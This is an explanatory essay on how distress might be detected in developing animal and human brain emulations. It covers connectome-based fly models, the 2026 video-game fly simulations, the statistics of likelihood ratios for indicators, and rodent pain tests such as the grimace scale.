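# Detecting distress in animal and human brain emulations during development

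## Brain emulation, distress and what a test can show

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular brain works by copying its structure and the dynamics of its parts. Nobody has yet built one that faithfully reproduces an animal's whole brain, but research groups have mapped the fruit fly's nervous system neuron by neuron and have run models built from those maps inside simulated bodies.

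If a faithful copy of a mouse's brain can feel what the mouse feels, it can be in distress, meaning any state that feels bad to its subject, including pain, fear and low mood. To detect distress, its builders would have to rely on indicators, which are behaviours or patterns of neural activity that count as evidence of it. Researchers worked out the existing indicators on living animals and people, but parts of an emulation in development are probably wrong. A wiring error might cause distress and also hide the usual signs of it, or produce those signs in an emulation that feels nothing.

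### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation does so by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. The same model could complain of toothache because the diarist did, even though nothing inside it corresponds to a nerve or a pain circuit. Emulations also vary in fidelity, which is how closely their activity and behaviour match those of the original brain.

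Building an emulation starts with a scan, which for now requires a dead brain, so any recording of the living brain has to be made first. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. The images show synapses well but reveal little about which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels a cell has. They also often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, keeps molecular labels in place and may provide some of the missing information.

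Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. This proofreading took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. A connectome describes one animal at one moment. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, whose individuals are unusually alike, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ from one animal to the next.

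The next step, working out how the cells and synapses behave, is the hardest. Most fly models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage drifts back towards rest while inputs push it up or down. In simplified form:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t − d)

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is its resting value, and τ is the time the voltage takes to settle. Aᵢⱼ counts the synapses from neuron j onto neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. The spikes of neuron j, written sⱼ, arrive after a delay d, and w is the strength of a single synapse. When Vᵢ crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The connectome supplies the counts in A. Everything else has to come from other experiments, fitting or guesswork, and even the signs in A depend on software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images.

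Recording more activity does not by itself determine the missing values. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, point out that many parameter settings can explain the same observed activity. They propose a "compiler", a machine-learning system that would estimate the properties of each synapse and cell from molecular images of tissue, with a stated uncertainty. To train it, laboratories would have to measure how pieces of tissue respond to controlled disturbances and image the same pieces in molecular detail. Standardised datasets of that kind do not exist yet.

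A recent fly model shows how an emulated circuit can malfunction. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned one female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 neurons and left every parameter at its previously published value. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which take part in learning about smells. In the model, it activated 68 per cent, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. Most of the excess activity came from a loop of neurons exciting one another in an earlier relay. One cell type that should have damped the response excited it instead, because the software had predicted the wrong transmitter. Reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength brought the response into a realistic range. A similar fault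 in a pain circuit could leave it active with no injury to the body.

Small brains are comparatively easy to simulate, since a single graphics processor can run an insect-sized network. Speed is less of a worry than what the models leave out. Most omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included neuropeptides. This is a serious gap for a study of distress because mammals reduce their own pain partly with opioid peptides. A mammalian model without them might reproduce the circuit that raises pain but lack the chemistry that lowers it.

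Finally, the model needs a body and a world, because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Minnick and colleagues connected the network to a body with two fixed rules. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of certain sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons moves the legs. Neither rule carries a signal from damaged tissue. Most simulated bodies also leave out hormones, hunger and the state of the gut, which all affect how an animal feels, if it feels anything.

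### Where the field stands

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an updated summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), counts a recording as whole-brain only if it covers at least 95 per cent of neurons and of brain volume. By that standard, nobody had yet recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any organism. The table combines the summary's neuron counts with the state of mapping and recording in the two versions of the report.

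| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map in 2025 | Best single-neuron recording in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten datasets from different animals | roughly half of the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons |
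| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about a million neurons in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | very small areas, in clinical settings |

These recordings have limits that the percentages don't reflect. Most use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent marker brightens as a neuron becomes active. The imaging typically runs at 1 to 30 frames per second, but many neurons fire faster than that. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal often has its head clamped.

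Brain mapping has progressed in 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the finished connectome of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The count is higher than the table's because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which lets modellers connect the brain to a virtual body. Vertebrate mapping is nearly as advanced. Harvard and Google are releasing Fish1, a zebrafish dataset with 187,053 cell bodies from the brain, spinal cord and ganglia. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project goes further by combining the wiring of a young zebrafish with recordings of the same animal's neural activity and behaviour, so modellers can check a simulated fish against the one that supplied the wiring.

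Recording has improved more slowly. In August, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* a method that tracks voltage in neurons throughout the brain and so can detect individual spikes, but it does not record from every neuron. The obstacle is partly physical. *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains* explains that a microscope collects a limited number of photons in a given time, so improving speed, sharpness or field of view leaves fewer photons for the other two.

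Computing power is less of a constraint. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that runs at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, a common estimate for the human brain, but no one has a human connectome to load into it. The three-page digest *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) calls experimental data the main barrier and suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For mice, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, says a coarse-grained "twin" of about 70 million neurons is feasible within five years. Such a twin would leave out much of the detail that an emulation is supposed to copy.

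Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain will learn to predict brain scans rather than copy anyone's neurons, so it is not a brain emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The fly models that spread online in September 2026, playing video games, do start from a real connectome, but Mineault says bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly.

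### Nociception, pain and distress

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. A person with a completely severed spinal cord may pull a leg away from a pinprick through a reflex in the cord below the injury, yet feel nothing. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, and treats nociception as a separate phenomenon. Pain can also occur without nociception. Many amputees, for example, feel pain in a limb that is no longer there.

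Suffering usually means distress that is severe or lasting, and it need not involve pain: grief and dread are examples. Some pain also hardly bothers the person who has it. Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but do not mind it. Their pain seems to lack negative valence, where valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is for its subject.

Neuroscientists also use "valence" without making any claim about experience. In the fly model, Minnick and colleagues use it for the balance between output neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance. Anyone with access to the model can calculate that balance, but a negative value would not show that the simulated fly feels bad. Likewise, a model that detects simulated injury and withdraws has nociception, or a copy of it, but this does not settle whether it feels pain.

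### Whether a computer model can feel

Many philosophers think that the right computation is enough for experience, whatever hardware runs it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that human brain emulations of sufficiently high fidelity would be conscious. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers. In his best-known argument for this view, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. The person's behaviour and reports never change. If experience faded along the way, the person would keep sincerely describing a headache that had already gone, without any fault of reasoning. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that the experience stays. Bostrom and Shulman add that a good theory should explain why people talk about consciousness, and they reject theories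 that let consciousness vary freely while the psychology stays fixed.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure and measures how far that structure forms a whole that can't be divided into independent parts. An ordinary computer scores very low on this measure, even while running a perfect model of a brain, because its circuits pass signals among only a few elements at a time. A chip with physical connections laid out like the brain's might score high. Other people doubt, on biological grounds, that an emulation would feel anything. John Searle argued that a simulated brain need not produce what a brain produces, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, connect feeling to the way a living body keeps itself alive, which a program doesn't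 have to do. Defenders of these views think a distress signal in an emulation describes the original animal's biology and shows nothing about the computer.

No experiment on an emulation's behaviour or neural activity can settle whether it can feel, because those who think it can and those who think it can't both expect a faithful copy to match the original in both respects. A test for distress therefore has to assume that the emulation can feel, and the chance that this assumption is false has to be accounted for separately. For animal emulations, there is also doubt about whether the original animal is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman consider dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows more likely than not to be conscious, but their examples don't include flies, the animals closest to being emulated.

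### Reading a test result

Two numbers describe how well an indicator works. Sensitivity is the share of distressed subjects in which it appears. Specificity is the share of subjects not in distress in which it is absent. Together they give the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a result should change one's mind:

- if the indicator appears: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- if it does not: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

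The odds of distress after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Bayes' rule in odds form).

Suppose that an emulation can feel and that about one run in ten at this stage of development involves distress, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The indicator has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. When it appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so the odds become 8 to 9 and the probability of distress rises to about 47 per cent. When it does not appear, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, and the probability falls to about 2.4 per cent. In 1,000 such runs, the indicator would appear in 80 of the 100 with distress and in 90 of the 900 without it. Slightly more than half of the positive results would therefore be false, even though the test seems good, because distress is uncommon.

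Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the model can feel should multiply the 47 per cent by 0.2, which gives about 9 per cent. A more sensitive or more specific indicator would raise the 47 per cent but wouldn't change the one-in-five chance that the model can feel.

Developers would also need evidence for the 80 and 90 per cent figures. In animals, researchers can compare injured subjects with healthy ones, or check whether a painkiller removes the indicator. Nobody has a set of emulations whose feelings are already known, so developers would have to use the animal's figures, which hold only as far as the emulation is faithful. If a fault in the emulation makes the indicator equally common in distressed and undistressed runs, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test result provides no evidence about distress.

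A test can fail by missing distress or by raising a false alarm. In the example, the test misses 20 distressed runs. Missing distress is worse in software than in a laboratory animal, because developers can copy a model, restart it and speed it up. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If so, a missed case copied a thousand times becomes a thousand cases. False alarms waste time and money, make a team more likely to ignore later alarms, and may delay research that would have spared living animals or helped patients.

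For a given indicator, a lower alarm threshold usually catches more distressed runs but also stops more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. A team that considers missing distress nine times as bad as pausing needlessly should pause whenever the probability of distress exceeds 10 per cent, even if the emulation is probably not suffering.

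## The simulated fruit flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Six months later Google and Janelia published the male fly connectome, and within days hobbyists had simulated flies playing *Minecraft*, *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Some people who saw the videos worried that the flies might be suffering.

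All of these flies fall far short of a faithful emulation. But several builders have explained how their flies work, so we can check whether any of the parts could indicate distress.

### The model behind the flies

Eon's fly and some of the hobby projects use the same brain model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from the FlyWire connectome of a female fly. It has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with identical electrical properties. Incoming spikes do not move a neuron's voltage directly. They add to a second quantity, g, which pulls the voltage up or down and then fades:

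dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ each time neuron j fires

The voltage v rests at V₀, −52 millivolts, and settles over a time T of 20 milliseconds, while g fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. The firing threshold is −45 millivolts, and after each spike the neuron ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. The strength of each connection is a simple product:

wⱼᵢ = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

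The sign is negative if neuron j's predicted transmitter is GABA or glutamate, and positive otherwise. The constant, 0.275 millivolts, is the same for every synapse in the brain and is the only value the team tuned. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

A single spike through a connection of 100 synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to g, but the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts because g fades faster than the voltage can follow. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which would take roughly 160 synapses or several inputs arriving close together.

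The results are good for such a simple model. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments on live flies, and 91 per cent agreed. The figure drops to 84 per cent without one large screen in which most cell types had no effect on feeding, because a model could score well on that screen by always predicting no effect. The wiring clearly matters. Sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one simulation out of 100 when the strengths were shuffled.

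The model also reproduces a reaction to something unpleasant, though the reaction amounts to a motor neuron firing less. When bitter-sensing neurons fire together with sugar-sensing ones, the motor neuron MN9 slows or stops, just as a live fly refuses bitter food. The model assumes that glutamate is inhibitory, and the effect disappeared when the team made it excitatory.

Some of the model's simplifications matter more for studying distress than for studying feeding. Every neuron has a resting firing rate of zero, so the whole brain is silent without a stimulus. Living brains are always active, and lasting pain or low mood presumably depends on activity that continues when nothing new is happening. The zero resting rate also hides the effect of inhibition. In live flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by switching off an inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the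 feeding circuit. In the model, that inhibitory neuron is already off, so Phantom does nothing. The model would also fail to show the effect of a circuit that limited pain through steady inhibition.

Like most fly models, this one leaves out neuromodulation. It treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as ordinary excitatory cells, which is a poor description of what they do. Its connection strengths never change, so it cannot learn.

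### Eon's fly and its body

Eon's engineers, including Philip Shiu, connected this brain to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the two interact. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes a response. The software converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands that move the body for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. The engineers note that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

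A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon picked a few by hand. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets forward speed, and aDN1 starts the cleaning of the antennae. MN9 represents feeding. The engineers also chose how much a given firing rate should change the fly's turning or speed, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

These neurons adjust separate controllers, which move the legs. Other researchers had trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies, so the walk looks lifelike and would look much the same whatever brain was giving the commands. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

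Vision contributes even less. A separate model calculates how the fly's visual neurons should respond and feeds the result into the brain, but Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing, so the fly reacts to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten. Eon presents the simulation as a research and demonstration platform, and says it does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

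### The male connectome in video games

Januszewski and Jain announced the male connectome on 3 September, and Janelia released it under a licence that lets anyone download and reuse it. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in *Minecraft* whose simulated neurons determined whether it flew, groomed or looked for food. His post started the craze, according to *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Other developers followed within days. Gizmodo (2026) described a fly-driven Mario who kept bumping into walls, and a fly that one user had tuned to strike the poses of "Y.M.C.A." in response to four tones.

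In many of these projects, the simulated brain contributes very little to the fly's behavior. Mineault, who looked for the source code behind them, found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome. Such a program can learn whatever combination of activity across thousands of neurons produces the right move, so good play shows that the training worked but provides little evidence about flies.

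*FlyJack* is a simulated fly that plays blackjack, built with Shiu's model and the older female connectome. The cards reach the brain as smells, with different totals setting different firing rates in the smell receptors, and a small trained readout determines whether the fly takes another card. The developer is unusually open about the fact that the brain's connections never change and that the fly's gestures and reactions are animated by hand, so any apparent distress at losing would come from the animator.

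### Grooming and escape as signs of distress

An observer looking for distress in Eon's fly would probably start with its behavior. The fly grooms because virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in its antennae. These excite a small brain circuit that activates aDN1, and the body controller then makes the forelegs brush the antennae. Real flies have this circuit, and Shiu's model had already correctly identified its main neurons.

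Even in a living fly, though, grooming is weak evidence of distress. Flies groom whenever they are dusty, and mild stimulation of many kinds of touch neuron is enough to start it. If contented flies groom about as often as distressed ones, seeing a fly groom barely changes the odds that it is distressed. Grooming that went on for hours or damaged the antennae would be more worrying, but in Eon's fly it could equally mean that an engineer had set the dust to build up too quickly, or that a loop of neurons was exciting itself.

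Escape would be a better sign, since flies flee from threats. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate descending neurons for escape. But the fly in the video looked calm because Eon had not yet given its body an escape behaviour. An observer would learn more by reading the escape neurons directly, because they can fire even when the body cannot flee.

Activity in those neurons would still show only that the brain had issued a command to flee. A jump away from a shadow can be over in a fraction of a second and does not require fear. Researchers who study pain in animals therefore look for effects that outlast the stimulus.

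### A pathway for harmful heat

Until recently nobody knew which neurons detect harm in an adult fly. Jones, Sustar and colleagues searched for them with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to light (*Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, 2025). They bred groups of flies, each with a light-sensitive channel in a different class of body-sensing neuron. The flies walked around a dish 10 centimetres wide while red light covered two opposite quarters for 30 seconds. Each fly received a score between −1 (always outside the lit quarters) and +1 (always inside them).

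Activating most classes of neuron, including those for touch and limb position, caused only brief grooming or a pause. When the light activated the multidendritic neurons of the abdomen, however, flies ran, jumped and left the lit quarters. They kept avoiding those quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light went off, and the avoidance grew stronger over successive trials.

To find out what these neurons normally detect, the team recorded their activity while touching the abdomen with a probe. The neurons responded to a 40°C probe but not to one at room temperature, and puncturing the abdomen had no consistent effect. In adult flies, they seem to detect harmful heat.

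The team also used a laser to activate the same neurons in headless flies, which kicked and groomed their abdomens but never managed a coordinated walk. Intact flies held on a floating ball doubled their walking speed within half a second and often jumped. Kicking and grooming at the site of an injury therefore need only the nerve cord, while running away needs the brain. Either a headless fly can be in pain, or kicking is a poor sign of pain.

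The wiring is consistent with this. These neurons make 49 per cent of their synapses onto ascending neurons, which carry signals up to the brain, compared with less than 30 per cent for touch and limb-position neurons. Jones and colleagues then activated three groups of ascending neurons separately, and each made flies walk faster. One group, which connects to the giant fibres that trigger take-off, also made flies jump, but they did not avoid the place afterwards. Another mainly affected walking. Only the third, which has links to dopamine neurons and memory circuits, produced lasting avoidance. The team did not silence any of the groups, so the results show what each pathway can cause but not whether a burned fly's response depends on it.

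Jones and colleagues conclude that adult flies meet several common criteria for pain: they have dedicated nociceptors and pathways from them to integrating centres in the brain, and they show lasting avoidance of harmful stimuli. This is reasonable evidence about flies, though the avoidance test isn't very specific, because flies can avoid a place that isn't painful. Activating "hot cells" in the antennae, which help a fly find comfortable temperatures, produced stronger avoidance than activating the nociceptors did.

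The criteria are easier for a simulated fly to meet than they look, because two of the three, nociceptors and pathways to the brain, are anatomical. A good connectome contains both, so even a stored file that has never been run would meet those two. Only lasting avoidance depends on what the simulation does.

Eon's fly could not have felt heat on its abdomen because the heat-sensing axons end in the nerve cord, which the fly's brain map leaves out. The map does include the upper ends of the ascending neurons, so a developer could stimulate those and observe the effects. The male connectome includes the nerve cord, so a developer using it could stimulate the nociceptors' axons directly.

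### Why a fly that cannot learn cannot pass

If a developer did this with Shiu's equations and repeated the experiment in a virtual dish, the model might well send commands to run while the light was on. Once the light went off, g would fall to 1 per cent of its value in about 23 milliseconds, and the voltages would return to rest in about a tenth of a second. The live flies kept up their avoidance for at least 300 times as long.

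By the start of the next trial, the model's voltages have returned to rest and its connection strengths are unchanged. If the stimulus is also the same, the response will be the same apart from random variation in the input, so it cannot grow from trial to trial as it did in the live flies. The model also cannot distinguish a quarter of the dish where it was stimulated from one where it was not, because the quarters look identical with the light off and nothing in its brain has changed.

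Such a model might appear to pass in two ways. First, a simulated fly that had run out of the lit area might take a while to wander back after the light went off. Comparing its path with that of a fly that had simply started in the same spot would expose this. Second, neurons that excite each other in a loop could keep firing after the stimulus, as the Kenyon cells did in the faulty model that Minnick and colleagues repaired. That might keep the fly running for a long time, but it would run wherever it was instead of avoiding one place.

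A model like this would not show lasting avoidance whether or not it was in distress, so the absence of lasting avoidance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't reassure anyone. The test works well enough on live flies, so the negative result shows that the model lacks something real flies have.

Developers could avoid this mistake by first checking that their model can learn something harmless, such as which smell goes with sugar. If it can't, there is no point in testing it for lasting avoidance. Tests of low mood in flies need the same check, because they begin by teaching the animal what two cues mean.

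The lack of learning might still matter because some people think a system has to learn in order to feel anything. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, guesses that a sentient AI would have to run continuously and learn, because he regards experience and learning as "basically the same thing". On that view, a fixed model is unlikely to be in distress because it can't feel at all, regardless of how it behaves in the dish.

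Adding a learning rule would make it possible to pass the test, but perhaps too easily. A program of a few lines can keep a score for each square of a grid and steer away from squares where the score has dropped. Such a program shows lasting avoidance, yet hardly anyone thinks it suffers. Passing the test would be stronger evidence if the rule came from measurements of real fly synapses and the developer had not tuned it to produce avoidance.

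### Dopamine cells and damage in *Doom*

One developer did set out to make a simulated fly learn from harm. On 6 September the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training the male connectome to play *Doom*, a game in which monsters shoot at the player. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting neural activity controls the player. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, "Damage triggers a stimulus to two PPL101 dopamine cells as reinforcement."

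He had good reasons to pick these cells. PPL101 is the connectome's name for a type of neuron that older papers call MB-MP1 or PPL1-γ1pedc. It belongs to PPL1, a cluster of dopamine neurons that flies need in order to learn from punishment. *Prior experience conditionally inhibits the expression of new learning in Drosophila* reports that learning to avoid a smell depends on this cluster whether the punishment is an electric shock, a bitter taste or heat. The review *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* describes flies that smelled an odour while researchers artificially activated their dopamine neurons. The flies later avoided the odour, although they had never received a shock.

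The learning takes place in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for memories of smell, where Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that favour approach or avoidance. If dopamine arrives while an odour is activating some of the Kenyon cells, it changes the strength of their connections, which shifts the balance between approach and avoidance the next time the fly meets the smell. Different dopamine neurons serve different zones of the mushroom body and produce memories that last for different lengths of time. Aso, Herb and colleagues (2012) blocked three of these pathways one at a time during training with shocks and found that each contributed only part of the memory (*Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*).

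PPL101 has a role in hunger as well as in the response to shock. In a well-fed fly, these neurons stop the fly from following smells it has learned to associate with sugar. When the fly is hungry, a signalling molecule called NPF inhibits the neurons, which lets the fly follow those smells. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* also describes slow waves of activity in the same cells that speed up about half an hour after a fly has been trained with nutritious sugar, and that go along with a lasting memory of the food. Because the cells can be active after a good meal as well as after a shock, using their activity to detect distress would produce false alarms in satisfied flies.

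In Wormuth's simulation, the activity of the PPL101 cells is an even weaker indicator, because he causes it himself. The cells fire whenever the game registers damage, whatever the rest of the network is doing, so their firing only confirms that the code works. Sending the damage signal through the heat-sensing neurons, without stimulating PPL101 directly, would be more informative. If the cells then fired, the model would at least have reproduced a step that connects harm to learning in the living animal.

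The effect of the stimulus depends on the rest of the program. A connectome contains no rule for how synapses change, so a developer has to write one. Under Shiu's equations, which treat dopamine as an ordinary excitatory transmitter, activating PPL101 would briefly raise the voltage of the cells it connects to, but the fly would learn nothing. With a realistic rule for how synapses change in the mushroom body, activating PPL101 would affect the simulated fly's memory roughly as a shock affects a real fly's.

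Even then, this would show only that the model had learned from a punishment signal. A real fly's response to a shock also involves many other parts of its brain and body, most of which these models leave out. Of the September projects, this one still comes closest to inflicting something bad on purpose. If later models become good enough for that to matter, developers could often train them with reward instead. Most neurons in another dopamine cluster, PAM, signal reward in live flies, and a developer could activate those whenever the simulated fly avoided a mistake.

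### The public reaction

The jokes made some people uneasy. One Reddit user suggested that the developers were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault, who also rejected talk of uploads, replied in bold type that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

The technical record strongly supports his claim about uploading. The neurons in these models are all identical, there are no hormones, and many of the models' most impressive behaviors come from a program trained on top. His claim about consciousness is harder to establish. A trained readout plays *Beat Saber*, which is a good reason not to treat the playing as evidence of experience, but the network underneath might still experience something. A better argument is that the simulated brain lacks so much. It is silent between stimuli and forgets each one within a fraction of a second, so even someone who thinks that real flies suffer has little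 reason to suspect that it does. Sandberg has proposed a more cautious default of assuming that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original animal has.

Webb agrees that the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, and he doesn't want the experiments to stop. He points out that scientists have bred and used many millions of real fruit flies. But he worries about developers' habits, because the data came from a living animal and the next connectome people download might come from a cat. He would like developers to start showing some respect now, in small ways, while the stakes are low.

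## Pain tests for mice, moved to a virtual cage

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, sees the same cruel impulse in a researcher pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse as in pinching a live mouse's tail. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he describes a similar scene in which a researcher wearing virtual reality gloves reaches into a simulated cage and pinches a rat. A live rat would squeal and run away. The question is whether a simulated rat that did the same would be in pain.

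Nobody has an emulated mouse to test, but laboratories have many ways of checking whether a live mouse is in pain. Each test relies on particular parts of the nervous system and body, and an unfinished emulation may lack some of them.

### The tail flick

A mouse whose tail is pinched first pulls it away. Laboratories measure reflexes like this more often than any other sign of pain because they are easy to trigger and time. In the von Frey test, an experimenter presses fine filaments of known stiffness against a paw to find the force at which the animal withdraws it half the time. The Hargreaves test measures how long the animal keeps its paw under a beam of heat. Li, Bao and Chen warn in *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* (2026) that such tests often miss ongoing pain and the emotional side of pain, which trouble patients most.

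The tail flick needs little more than the spinal cord, so an emulated cord might produce it perfectly without a brain. If only the brain were emulated, the tail would never flick, whatever the brain felt.

Even in a whole animal, reflexes can stay the same while the unpleasantness changes. *Parallel Spinal Pathways for Transmitting Reflexive and Affective Dimensions of Nocifensive Behaviors* describes mice in which one class of skin nerve fibre responded to light. Healthy mice withdrew a paw when light shone on it, but they did not avoid the place where it happened. Mice with a nerve injury licked much more in response to the same light and avoided the place, but the number of reflexes did not change.

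Drugs can also affect pain reflexes without changing how bad the pain feels, or the reverse. *Ketamine reduces aversion in rodent pain models* reports that in rats with a nerve injury, a single dose of ketamine reduced learned avoidance of painful stimulation for at least five days but eased sensitivity to touch only briefly. In *Cingulate Alpha-2A Adrenoceptors Mediate the Effects of Clonidine on Spontaneous Pain*, clonidine made mice less sensitive to touch two weeks after a nerve injury, but they showed no preference for the place where they had received it. Clonidine is a sedative, so it may have interfered with learning. Still, a developer who saw an emulated mouse's reflexes weaken could not assume that it felt better.

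### The mouse's face

The Mouse Grimace Scale, introduced in 2010, scores five features of a mouse's face: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ears pulled back and apart, and whiskers moved from their usual position. Each feature gets 0 if absent, 1 if moderate and 2 if severe, and the average is the mouse's score.

To test the scale, its developers injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which causes abdominal cramps. They showed photographs from before and after the injection to seven people who did not know which were which. On average, the seven classified 72 per cent of the photographs correctly, and sharper cameras later raised the figure above 97 per cent. In a separate experiment, morphine reduced the grimace caused by an inflamed bladder but did not change the faces of healthy mice. This suggests that morphine reduced the grimace by relieving pain, not simply by relaxing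 the face.

If sensitivity and specificity were both 97 per cent, a grimace would have a likelihood ratio of about 32 and would raise a 10 per cent probability of pain to 78 per cent. But the developers took the pain photographs while mice were visibly cramping, and many other pains don't show so clearly. Of the 14 kinds of pain they tried, those lasting between about ten minutes and a few hours were the most likely to change the face. Nerve injuries, which presumably hurt for weeks, did not change it. A 700-gram clip on the tail, the test closest to Sandberg's pinch, produced no change that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A calm face after a pinch is therefore weak evidence against pain even in a live mouse.

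A mouse can also grimace when it isn't in pain. Sleep, grooming and illness change the face in similar ways, and restraining a mouse raises its grimace score. Baseline scores also differ between strains. Li and colleagues cite a study in which male mice of the common C57BL/6 strain scored lower than males of two others. A developer should therefore compare an emulation with mice of the strain it came from.

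A small fault in an emulation could remove the grimace and leave other reactions intact. The scale's developers damaged the front of the insula, a region of the cortex, in four mice. After an acid injection, these mice grimaced less but cramped as often as before. They may have minded the pain less, since people with insula damage can develop pain asymbolia, in which they feel pain but aren't bothered by it. In an emulation, though, the same change could come from an error in the wiring between the insula and the face.

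Even a very accurate mouse emulation might not show pain in its face. Faunalytics' *Automated Pain Detection In Farmed Animals* notes that some prey animals have evolved to mask pain, and the emulation might do the same when a large virtual hand reaches into its cage.

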